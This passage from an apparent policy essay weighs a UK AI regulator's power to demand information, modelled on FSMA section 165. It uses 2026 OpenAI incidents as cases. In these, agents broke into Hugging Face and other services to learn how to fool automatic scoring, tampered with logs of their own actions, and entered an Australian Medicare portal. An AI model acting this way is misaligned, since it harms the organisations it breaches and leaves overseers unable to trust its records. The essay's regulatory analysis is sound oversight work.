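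However, a notice would have been of little use before the attack became public. On 15 July nobody outside OpenAI would have thought to ask about escaped agents, and OpenAI didn't know what they had done. Wills would also let supervisors interview employees and observe internal meetings, where somebody might mention a problem that no document records. That would uncover more problems, but it requires staff who know the company well. A new regulator could start sending notices much sooner, and they would be most useful once it had some initial evidence of a problem.

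### An objective test tied to functions

Wills accepts that supervisors with wide discretion may make arbitrary or biased decisions, and his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, acknowledges that their accountability is sometimes limited. Section 165's objective test partly addresses this problem, because it lets a developer challenge an irrelevant question in court.

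A developer could also use the test to obstruct the regulator. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) emphasises that researchers disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. If the regulator asked for the results of experiments in which a model had deceived its developer, the developer might reply that they reveal nothing about how the model behaves in ordinary use, so the regulator doesn't reasonably require them. Bank supervisors seldom face this argument, because everyone agrees that a bank running out of cash is in danger.

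Parliament could answer the objection by giving the regulator the function of finding out how serious the risks are. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that helping policymakers and the public understand the risks is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. The regulator could then justify asking for the deception experiments because nobody is sure what they mean.

Almost any research document could help somebody understand AI risk, so the test would exclude very little. Parliament could restore some of the limit by listing the risks the regulator should study, such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

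### A reasonable period, and a faster route for emergencies

An AI regulator would need to be able to demand information both immediately and over a longer period, as section 165 allows, because the facts about an incident emerge gradually. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. A week later it added that they had also used accounts on four other online services. In August METR and Redwood reported that the agents could already produce answers by the time they attacked Hugging Face, and that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scoring system worked so that they could fool it.

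OpenAI's first explanation was therefore incomplete at best, although the company had called its findings preliminary. A regulator that demanded a complete account within two days would have received much the same explanation. The regulator would have done better to ask for a few urgent facts within a day and a full account several weeks later.

A one-day deadline would not be unusual. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

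Very short deadlines are a problem because the people who know the answers are usually busy stopping the attack. This is a good reason to restrict emergency requests to two or three facts that the regulator would act on immediately. A developer should also be able to label an answer as provisional and correct it later. Otherwise its lawyers will probably spend the first day working out how to disclose as little as possible.

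### Verification

Section 165 lets the regulator require a firm to verify its answers. This power would be at least as useful for AI, but a manager's signature would not always be enough. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A manager could check those logs carefully and sign them in good faith without realising they were false.

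The regulator could require the developer to compare its logs with copies that the agents could not change. It could also compare the logs with the victim's records. Hugging Face's own report, published in late July with code and evidence from its systems, would have been a useful check on OpenAI's account.

Independent reviewers might be hard to find. Few people outside the large developers have the necessary skills, and outside researchers often rely on the developers for data. METR and Redwood reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, using transcripts it supplied. Their findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so this kind of review is worth having. But a regulator could have chosen the reviewers itself and let them examine May and June as well.

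### Reach across a corporate group

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Some risks don't come from the properties of any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable research secret, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a capable agent that knows little about biological weapons and the other is a less capable agent that knows a lot about them.

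The Hugging Face incident supports the argument for covering unreleased models. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so a law that covered only released models would not have applied to that model.

Section 165 already applies to companies rather than products, and it lets the regulator obtain documents held by a parent or sister company. This would fill a gap in Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative law, which would cover any "individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. A developer could divide $1.8 billion equally among three subsidiaries and argue that none of them was covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan do mention regulating "closely related groups of entities", which Parliament could do by counting the whole group's spending.

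FSMA's definition of a group is probably too broad for AI developers. A 20% shareholding can be enough to make an investor part of the group, so a large investor could receive notices about research it had never seen and could not obtain. A test based on control would be fairer.

The main difficulty is that most of these groups are foreign. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, an Oxford policy brief, argues that UK regulation of frontier AI must cover foreign entities. Parliament can easily write such a law, but an American parent company might still refuse to answer.

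### Penalties for false answers

FSMA's offence of giving false information would be easy to copy because it applies to anyone who answers a notice. It also distinguishes fairly between mistakes and lies. Under a similar law, OpenAI's incomplete explanation in July would not have been a crime if the company believed it and was not reckless. A manager who knew of another victim and deliberately left it off a list of victims could have faced prosecution.

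A manager who is afraid of signing a false statement might prefer not to know the truth. Ball and Ramakrishnan identify a similar problem with laws that apply only to models with dangerous properties, which give developers a reason not to look for those properties. If a regulator could demand information and documents, the manager might also tell engineers to discuss bad news by phone instead of writing it down. A separate duty to monitor models and keep records would do more to prevent this than a longer prison sentence.

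In the related field of cybersecurity, peers recently debated making executives personally liable under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. Personal penalties would put more pressure on managers based in London than on those who never visit Britain.

### Confidentiality for what developers supply

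Under section 348, officials who disclose a firm's confidential information can go to prison. A developer would probably be more candid if its secrets had the same protection, especially when competitors would pay a great deal for them.

A criminal penalty for officials does little to stop hackers, and Wills notes that access to companies' information could make supervisors a target. If a regulator collected every developer's unpublished test results, they would be very useful to anyone trying to misuse the models. After an AI-assisted attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in late 2026, a developer could reasonably question whether the government would keep its documents safe.

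Section 165 lets the regulator decide where a firm must produce documents, which partly solves the problem of keeping sensitive material secure. An AI regulator could require a developer to produce its most sensitive material at the developer's office, and send two specialists to read it there. The regulator would then hold only the specialists' notes, which it would still have to protect.

Too much secrecy would also be harmful. If OpenAI told the regulator that its AI agents had hacked a small company in Leeds, the regulator would need to warn that company. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended that AISI be able to share relevant information with other regulators and the public, for clearly defined purposes and with respect for trade secrets. An AI regulator would need similar permission, and should be able to warn victims without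 the developer's consent.

### An invented notice to OpenAI

The notice below is invented. Suppose Parliament had already created an AI regulator with a power copied from section 165. The regulator's function is to assess serious risks to the public from frontier AI and how well developers manage them. On Wednesday 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, the regulator sends the company a notice with six items.

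| Item | Deadline | Reasonably required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A list of all outside organisations whose systems the agents entered | 23 July, with weekly updates | Yes, because the regulator may need to warn them |
| 2. The instructions that researchers gave the agents | 24 July | Yes, because they help to show whether the agents did something nobody had asked for |
| 3. Existing reports on how well GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, can hack and how often it exceeds its instructions | 29 July | Yes, because they help the regulator judge whether a similar attack is likely |
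| 4. Papers about the incident that went to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | 5 August | Probably |
| 5. All documents and messages about the safety of OpenAI's models | 5 August | No |
| 6. A chronology of the incident, with a named senior officer's confirmation that the final version is accurate and complete | Provisional version by 29 July, final version by 19 August | Yes, because the regulator needs to know what went wrong and when staff noticed |

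Item 1 has the shortest deadline because other victims may still be in danger. The notice requires updates because the first list would have been incomplete, since OpenAI was still finding affected accounts a week after its disclosure.

The instructions in item 2 already exist and are probably short, so two days is enough. The reports in item 3 also exist, but OpenAI may keep them in several places, so the regulator allows a week.

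OpenAI has a better argument against item 4. In July it said it had introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" and was briefing the committee on their effects. It could tell the regulator what the controls were and argue that the committee's discussions were outside the regulator's functions. But those functions include assessing how developers manage risk, and the papers might show that somebody wanted to relax the controls to speed up research. A judge would probably accept that as a reason to require the papers. The two-week deadline gives OpenAI's lawyers time to remove legal advice from them.

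In item 6, the regulator should ask OpenAI to start the chronology with the first time an agent in these tests tried to leave its environment. On 22 July the regulator does not know that the events began in May, and a chronology starting on 1 July would miss the early warnings. OpenAI took about five weeks to publish its own report, so it might fairly ask for one more week than the notice allows.

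By late August the regulator would have known some things that OpenAI published anyway. It would have gained most from the instructions, the committee papers and a better version of item 5.

### Redrafting the item that fails

Item 5 is too broad because "safety" could include an experiment on deception, a complaint about working hours or a joke in a chat channel. The regulator also has no realistic plan for reading millions of messages, so it would struggle to persuade a judge that it required them.

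What the regulator really wants to know is whether Hugging Face was an isolated case. It could replace item 5 with this:

> By 12 August, the developer must provide every report or automatic alert since 1 January 2026 that a model under test had reached a system it had no permission to use. For each one, the developer must give the date, the model and what staff did about it.

The redrafted item passes because OpenAI's staff could identify these records and the answer would help the regulator decide whether it was dealing with one accident or a pattern.

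OpenAI might object that most automatic alerts are false alarms and offer only those an employee had reviewed. The regulator should refuse, because OpenAI had missed warning signs and an alert that nobody read could be the most important one. The regulator could reduce OpenAI's work by accepting an unedited export from the monitoring system, with comments only on the alerts that staff had investigated.

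### The same items under a national security remit

Suppose that Parliament had given the regulator the narrower function of identifying threats from frontier AI to the UK's national security, and that OpenAI received the same items, including the redrafted item 5.

| Item | National security remit | Broad safety remit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organisations the agents entered | Passes | Passes |
| 2. Instructions to the agents | Probably passes | Passes |
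| 3. Test reports | Passes for hacking, doubtful for exceeding instructions | Passes |
| 4. Committee papers | Mostly fails | Probably passes |
| 5. Original demand for everything about safety | Fails | Fails |
| 5. Redrafted list of unauthorised access | Passes for serious intrusions, doubtful for minor ones | Passes |
| 6. Chronology | Passes for the attack, doubtful for how managers responded | Passes |

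The whole list of organisations still passes, because the regulator cannot tell whether a British power company is on the list without seeing all of it. The instructions probably pass too, since a model that attacks other systems without being told to could be a security threat in itself.

Demanding the committee papers is much harder to justify, because a disagreement among directors about the speed of research concerns how a company is run. The regulator could ask for any passages about foreign spies or stolen models, but probably not for the rest.

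The choice of remit would matter even more if a developer discovered that its chatbot had given thousands of people dangerous advice about their medicines. The national security regulator could ask almost nothing, while the regulator with the broad remit could ask how many people had received the advice and when the developer found out.

A narrow remit makes the questions easier for a developer to predict. It also makes the regulator less likely to take on new subjects every year, a danger Wills identifies. However, English judges are reluctant to second-guess the government on national security, and some of the evidence may be secret. Under the narrow remit, OpenAI might therefore have a stronger legal argument against the committee papers request but find it harder to persuade a court to examine the regulator's reasons closely.

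The Tony Blair Institute advised against describing either a frontier AI bill or AISI's role solely in terms of national security. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also envisages a broad remit, since it wants a new law to fill gaps, including in controls on training and on the models developers use internally.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is narrower in a different way. According to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, it deals with hacking and with physical or operational disruption to essential and digital services, and twelve regulators share responsibility for it. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in October that incident reporting might apply only to the "victims" and not to AI companies. In July, a regulator limited to victims could have questioned Hugging Face about the break-in,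 but could not have sent OpenAI any of the six items.

Parliament could give the regulator a broad remit but still limit what it can ask by listing specific functions, such as investigating serious AI incidents, assessing dangerous capabilities, and checking how developers control both. Every item in the invented notice except the original item 5 should then be allowed. A question about political bias or copyright would be allowed only if the regulator could connect it to one of those functions.

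## Which features would not transfer, and what could replace them?

Section 165 relies on several things that the UK has for banks but lacks for frontier AI developers: a permission to operate that the regulator can withdraw, a duty to report problems without being asked, records in a standard form, supervisors who can interpret them, and staff and money within reach of British courts. Parliament could create reasonable substitutes for the duty and the records. The threat of withdrawing permission would be harder to replace, because the UK would need to find something else that a foreign developer is afraid of losing.

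### Something to lose

A bank that keeps ignoring its regulator's notices can lose its permission to operate. A developer that ignored a similar notice might face a fine or contempt proceedings, but it could keep selling its model. Parliament could strengthen the regulator's power over developers in several ways.

| Substitute | How it would work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | A minister names the companies that must answer notices, as the Treasury does with critical third parties | The company gains duties but still has no permission to lose |
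| Registration | Companies above a set size must register before they offer a model in the UK, and must name a senior person responsible for their answers | Registration means little unless the regulator can suspend it |
| Licensing | A company needs the regulator's approval before it trains or releases a powerful model | Nobody has agreed what the company should have to prove |

Designation would be quick because few companies train frontier models. But a minister might hesitate to name an American company during trade talks. Registration avoids this problem, since the law sets the threshold and each company has to work out whether it has met it.

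Licensing AI developers would follow financial regulation most closely, but it is also the hardest feature to justify at present. The PRA can check a new bank's capital against a published rule, but no similar standard exists for the safety of an AI model. A licensing body would probably end up approving almost every applicant or refusing some on grounds that other experts disputed. Licensing could also protect the leading companies, because a new competitor would have to pay for its application before it had any customers.

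*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing in 2023. It adds that the politics have shifted dramatically since then, and that the US federal government has opposed even states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. OpenAI's earlier support is also weak evidence for licensing, because a market leader has less to fear from a licence than its challengers do.

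For an information power, registration is probably enough. The regulator needs to know whom to write to and who will sign the reply, and it doesn't have to decide first whether the model is safe. If it could suspend the registration of a developer that persistently refused to answer, the developer would have a reason to comply. A critic could fairly say that this amounts to a licence. The threat would also be hard to carry out against OpenAI, for the same reason that the FCA would not close Barclays over a late answer. A ban on signing new business customers until the developer answered would be a more credible threat.

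### The Medicare portal

A section 165 notice is useful only if the regulator knows what to ask for. Financial firms also have a duty of openness, which covers much of what the regulator wouldn't know to request, but AI developers have no such duty in the UK. An incident in Australia illustrates what can happen without this duty.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

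| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal and retrieved public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion while reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
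| 11 September | Staff at the agency found the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The agent had read parts of the server's internal files and settings and created a small test file there.

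OpenAI therefore knew about the intrusion for at least 29 days before it told the Australians. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but that he now thought it better to inform people early, even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email.

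A regulator with a power like section 165 could have shortened the delay if it had thought to act after the Hugging Face attack in July. For example, the weekly list of hacked organisations that the invented notice requires from OpenAI should have included the Medicare portal in August. But the regulator would have needed a reason to look at OpenAI, and Australia had no particular reason to think the Hugging Face attack concerned it.

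The obvious substitute is a duty to report incidents, which could be modelled on the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill would require organisations to report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, with a fuller report due within 72 hours. It would cover significant security incidents even if they did not immediately disrupt a service, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill was still before Parliament in late November, and the House of Lords was due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

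A 24-hour rule would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion by about 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. The rule would have made no difference during the previous eight weeks, when nobody had noticed the intrusion, so developers would also need a duty to monitor their agents. The reporting duty has to fall on the developer because Services Australia could not have reported a break-in it didn't know about.

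OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which removes much of the political difficulty. Defining which incidents must be reported is harder. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. A regulator might receive thousands of trivial reports if developers also had to report every failed break-in attempt, such as the one on the Institute of Health and Welfare, but it would miss early warnings if they reported only successful break-ins.

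In October 2026 the UK government said it would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). One workable compromise would be to require an immediate report when an agent gets into somebody else's system and a monthly summary of failed attempts.

A developer might also worry that its report would be used against it. The Australian government is considering whether the Medicare intrusion broke the law, so a company that reported a similar intrusion within a day could be giving evidence to prosecutors. Parliament could bar prosecutors from relying on the report itself but still let them use the underlying logs.

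Even a good reporting rule would be narrower than the duty of openness. In 2010, Prudential's regulator expected to hear about its planned takeover of AIA, even though there had been no accident to report. Banks know roughly what their supervisors expect after decades of rules and conversations. Developers would have no such history with a new AI regulator, so it would do better to start with a list of reportable events. The list would give developers certainty, but a developer could comply with it and still not disclose a danger that nobody had foreseen when it was written. Parliament could add a general duty of openness once the regulator and developers had some experience of the list.

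### Comparable records, and tests nobody has run

Banks prepare their accounts under common standards, auditors check them, and regulators collect much of the same data in standard returns. If the PRA asks two banks for their capital ratios, it can compare the answers.

Safety tests for AI models are much less uniform. Suppose two developers have each tested whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The first asked 200 questions once each, with the model's safeguards on, and got dangerous answers to 2% of them. The second set 50 harder tasks, allowed ten attempts at each with the safeguards off, and got dangerous answers to 30%. The second developer's model might well be safer. A regulator could make both developers fill in the same spreadsheet, but this would not make the results comparable.

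Some test results may not exist, and section 165 probably does not oblige a company to run a test just to answer a notice. If nobody has tested whether a model can switch off its own monitoring, the developer can truthfully reply that it doesn't know.

The structure of FSMA supports this reading. A regulator that wants new analysis from an outside expert uses section 166, which has its own rules on who does the work. That suggests Parliament did not expect section 165 to cover everything a regulator might want to find out.

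Bank stress tests are a weak precedent for using a power like section 165 to compel new tests of AI models. A bank can estimate its losses in an imaginary recession from the loans on its books, and PRA rules separately require banks to carry out stress tests. A new test of an AI model is closer to a laboratory experiment. It might take weeks of work and a lot of computing power, and the result would depend on choices such as the number of attempts.

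Parliament could instead require developers to run certain tests and keep the results, and give the regulator an express power to order further tests. To limit the extra work, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on UK AI regulation, recommends following developers' existing international safety commitments and the EU's requirements for the most powerful systems. The British regulator could then often accept documents that developers had written for the EU, but it would also inherit any weaknesses in the EU's approach.

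The science of testing AI models is young, so if Parliament required a common set of tests, it might lock in poor ones, and developers might train their models to do well on them. The Tony Blair Institute recommended leaving evaluation metrics and reporting formats to expert authorities instead of writing them into an Act. A modest first step would be to standardise how developers describe their tests, which they could do now without agreeing on which tests are best. They could report each result with the version of the model, the state of its safeguards, the number of attempts and who marked the answers.

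### People who can read the answers

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI began to review about 50 petabytes of data for signs that its agents had misbehaved. That much data would fill tens of thousands of ordinary laptops. Information Age reports that the company is using its own AI models and around 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, or about $180 million over a full year.

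A British regulator could not repeat that work. It would have to ask for samples and summaries, and employ staff who could tell when a summary left out something important. The FCA had plenty of information about London Capital & Finance and still missed the danger, so a new regulator with the same power and fewer experts could easily do worse.

The FCA and the PRA fund their supervision by charging financial firms annual fees, which are generally higher for larger firms. The fees let the regulators hire specialists without using taxpayers' money. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators do something similar. Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes a periodic charge for general oversight and charges for specific work.

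In 2024, the Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of AI safety testing. The government had then set aside £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade, but only £10 million to start building AI skills at existing regulators. Most of the expertise therefore went to a body that could not demand anything. A new regulator could borrow AISI's staff for its first few years, although this would leave AISI with fewer people to test models.

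A levy on AI developers would also be less stable than the FCA's. The FCA spreads its costs over tens of thousands of firms, while a frontier AI regulator might have ten. If one of them paid a fifth of the budget and threatened to leave the UK, the regulator might hesitate to send it a difficult notice. The government could guarantee a minimum budget to reduce that pressure. Funding would not entirely solve the hiring problem, because developers want the same people and can pay them far more.

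Outside evaluators could do some of the reading. Anthropic is promoting a US bill under which independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine each developer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the developer could pay the evaluators as long as this did not affect their independence, and the evaluators would have to report imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours. The bill focuses on risks of at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries, so an intrusion like the Medicare one would probably not count.

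An evaluator who hopes the developer will hire them again has a reason to be lenient. Section 166 offers a better arrangement because it lets the regulator appoint the expert and recover the cost from the firm. But the regulator still needs a few people who can choose a good expert and understand the expert's report.

### Leverage over companies based abroad

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the leading developers' staff, records and assets are in the US or China. Parliament can still pass a law that covers these developers. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, that Bill covers companies that provide relevant services in the UK even if they are not established there.

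At least one British proposal has had a narrower territorial reach. When the House of Lords voted to make it an offence to supply certain dangerous chatbots, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson objected that the offences would apply only to UK-based companies (de Wolfe, *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*).

A developer in San Francisco could still leave a notice unanswered, and American courts do not normally collect another country's fines. The regulator would need to rely on what the developer has or wants in Britain:

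- Revenue: a court might be able to collect a fine from the company's British bank accounts or from money that British customers owe it.
- People: a registered developer could have to name a senior manager in the UK who is personally responsible for its answers.
- Government contracts: departments could buy models only from developers that answer the regulator's notices.
- Access to the market: the regulator could restrict a developer's sales until it replied.

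Ministers may already be moving towards the last of these. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September 2026 ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Such a power would address dangerous systems rather than failures to answer information requests, but Parliament could extend it to cover a developer that refused to say whether its system was dangerous.

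If the regulator blocked a leading model, Britain would suffer too. British programmers and hospitals would lose a tool that their competitors abroad still had, while the developer would lose only its British sales. If the model were open-weight, people would already have copies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that companies might leave the UK market if they faced requirements they did not already meet elsewhere, and that the Trump administration might regard foreign regulation of American models as overreach.

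Government contracts are therefore probably the best place to start, because ministers can change what the government buys without cutting off other users. The regulator can also make refusal look unreasonable by asking mainly for documents the developer has already given to the European Commission.

Embarrassment also puts some pressure on companies to cooperate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) describes how Kwon flew from the US to apologise in person and said that OpenAI had introduced immediate notification of breaches. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, declined to appear. Australia got a useful hearing, but at the height of a scandal, when a company most wants to seem cooperative. A regulator making a routine request when there is no scandal would have much less leverage.

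### Would developers share more if nobody forced them?

Developers already give AISI things that a bank supervisor could not demand under section 165, including working models before their release, though no law requires them to. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

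Compulsion could make developers more guarded. An engineer who regards AISI's staff as fellow researchers may mention a strange result that nobody has asked about. If the same remark could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers will want to review it first, and AISI may get a less informative answer. The Tony Blair Institute argued similarly in 2024 that AISI should not become a regulator, because this would threaten its trusted position with industry.

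That is a good reason to give the power to another body, but a weaker reason to have no power at all, since the FCA gets much of its information by asking informally and keeps section 165 in reserve. However, a bank cannot opt out of FCA supervision, whereas a developer can stop inviting AISI to test its models, and might do so if it thought AISI would pass everything it learned to the regulator. Parliament could limit AISI to passing on evidence of serious danger, though the regulator would then miss some useful information.

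The record of voluntary access is also less reassuring than Narayan's claim suggests. He was defending his own government's policy, and within weeks the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. The EU's powers had only just taken effect, so his comparison is little evidence of what compulsion can achieve.

The Medicare case supports both sides. OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to tell Services Australia anything, yet it sent the email and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But it also chose when to send the email and whom to tell.

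### Would a new power delay British releases?

The best evidence on delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI). The paper examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 7% were delayed or withheld in the UK and 11% in the EU, the figures Smith cited. Meta had the highest rate, at about 15% of its releases in the UK.

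Based on public sources, the study tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays it found to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially the rules on training models with personal data. The study has not been formally peer reviewed, and companies do not always explain their decisions, so the exact number is uncertain, but regulation does seem to have held back some releases from British users.

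More encouragingly, British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a widely used index of AI capabilities. The researchers found no case in the first five months of 2026 of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in the UK or the EU. They suggested that American national security concerns might now be the greater barrier, since US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos.

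These findings do not show that an information power would cause similar delays. Data protection law can make it unlawful to train or run a model in a particular way, so a company may have to change the product before releasing it. But a company that receives a request for its incident log can answer it while releasing the model. The closest comparison would be the EU's AI Act, and the study found no strong evidence that it had delayed releases. However, the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, after the study period ended, so this is a weak test.

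*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, a co-author of the study it covers, wants policymakers to take delays into account when they design AI rules. For a power based on section 165, the main risk would come from linking notices to release dates. If a developer had to answer forty questions before each British launch, it might launch in the US first and deal with the questions later. If the duty to answer instead applied to any large developer with British customers, a developer could not avoid a question by holding back one model and would have little reason to try.
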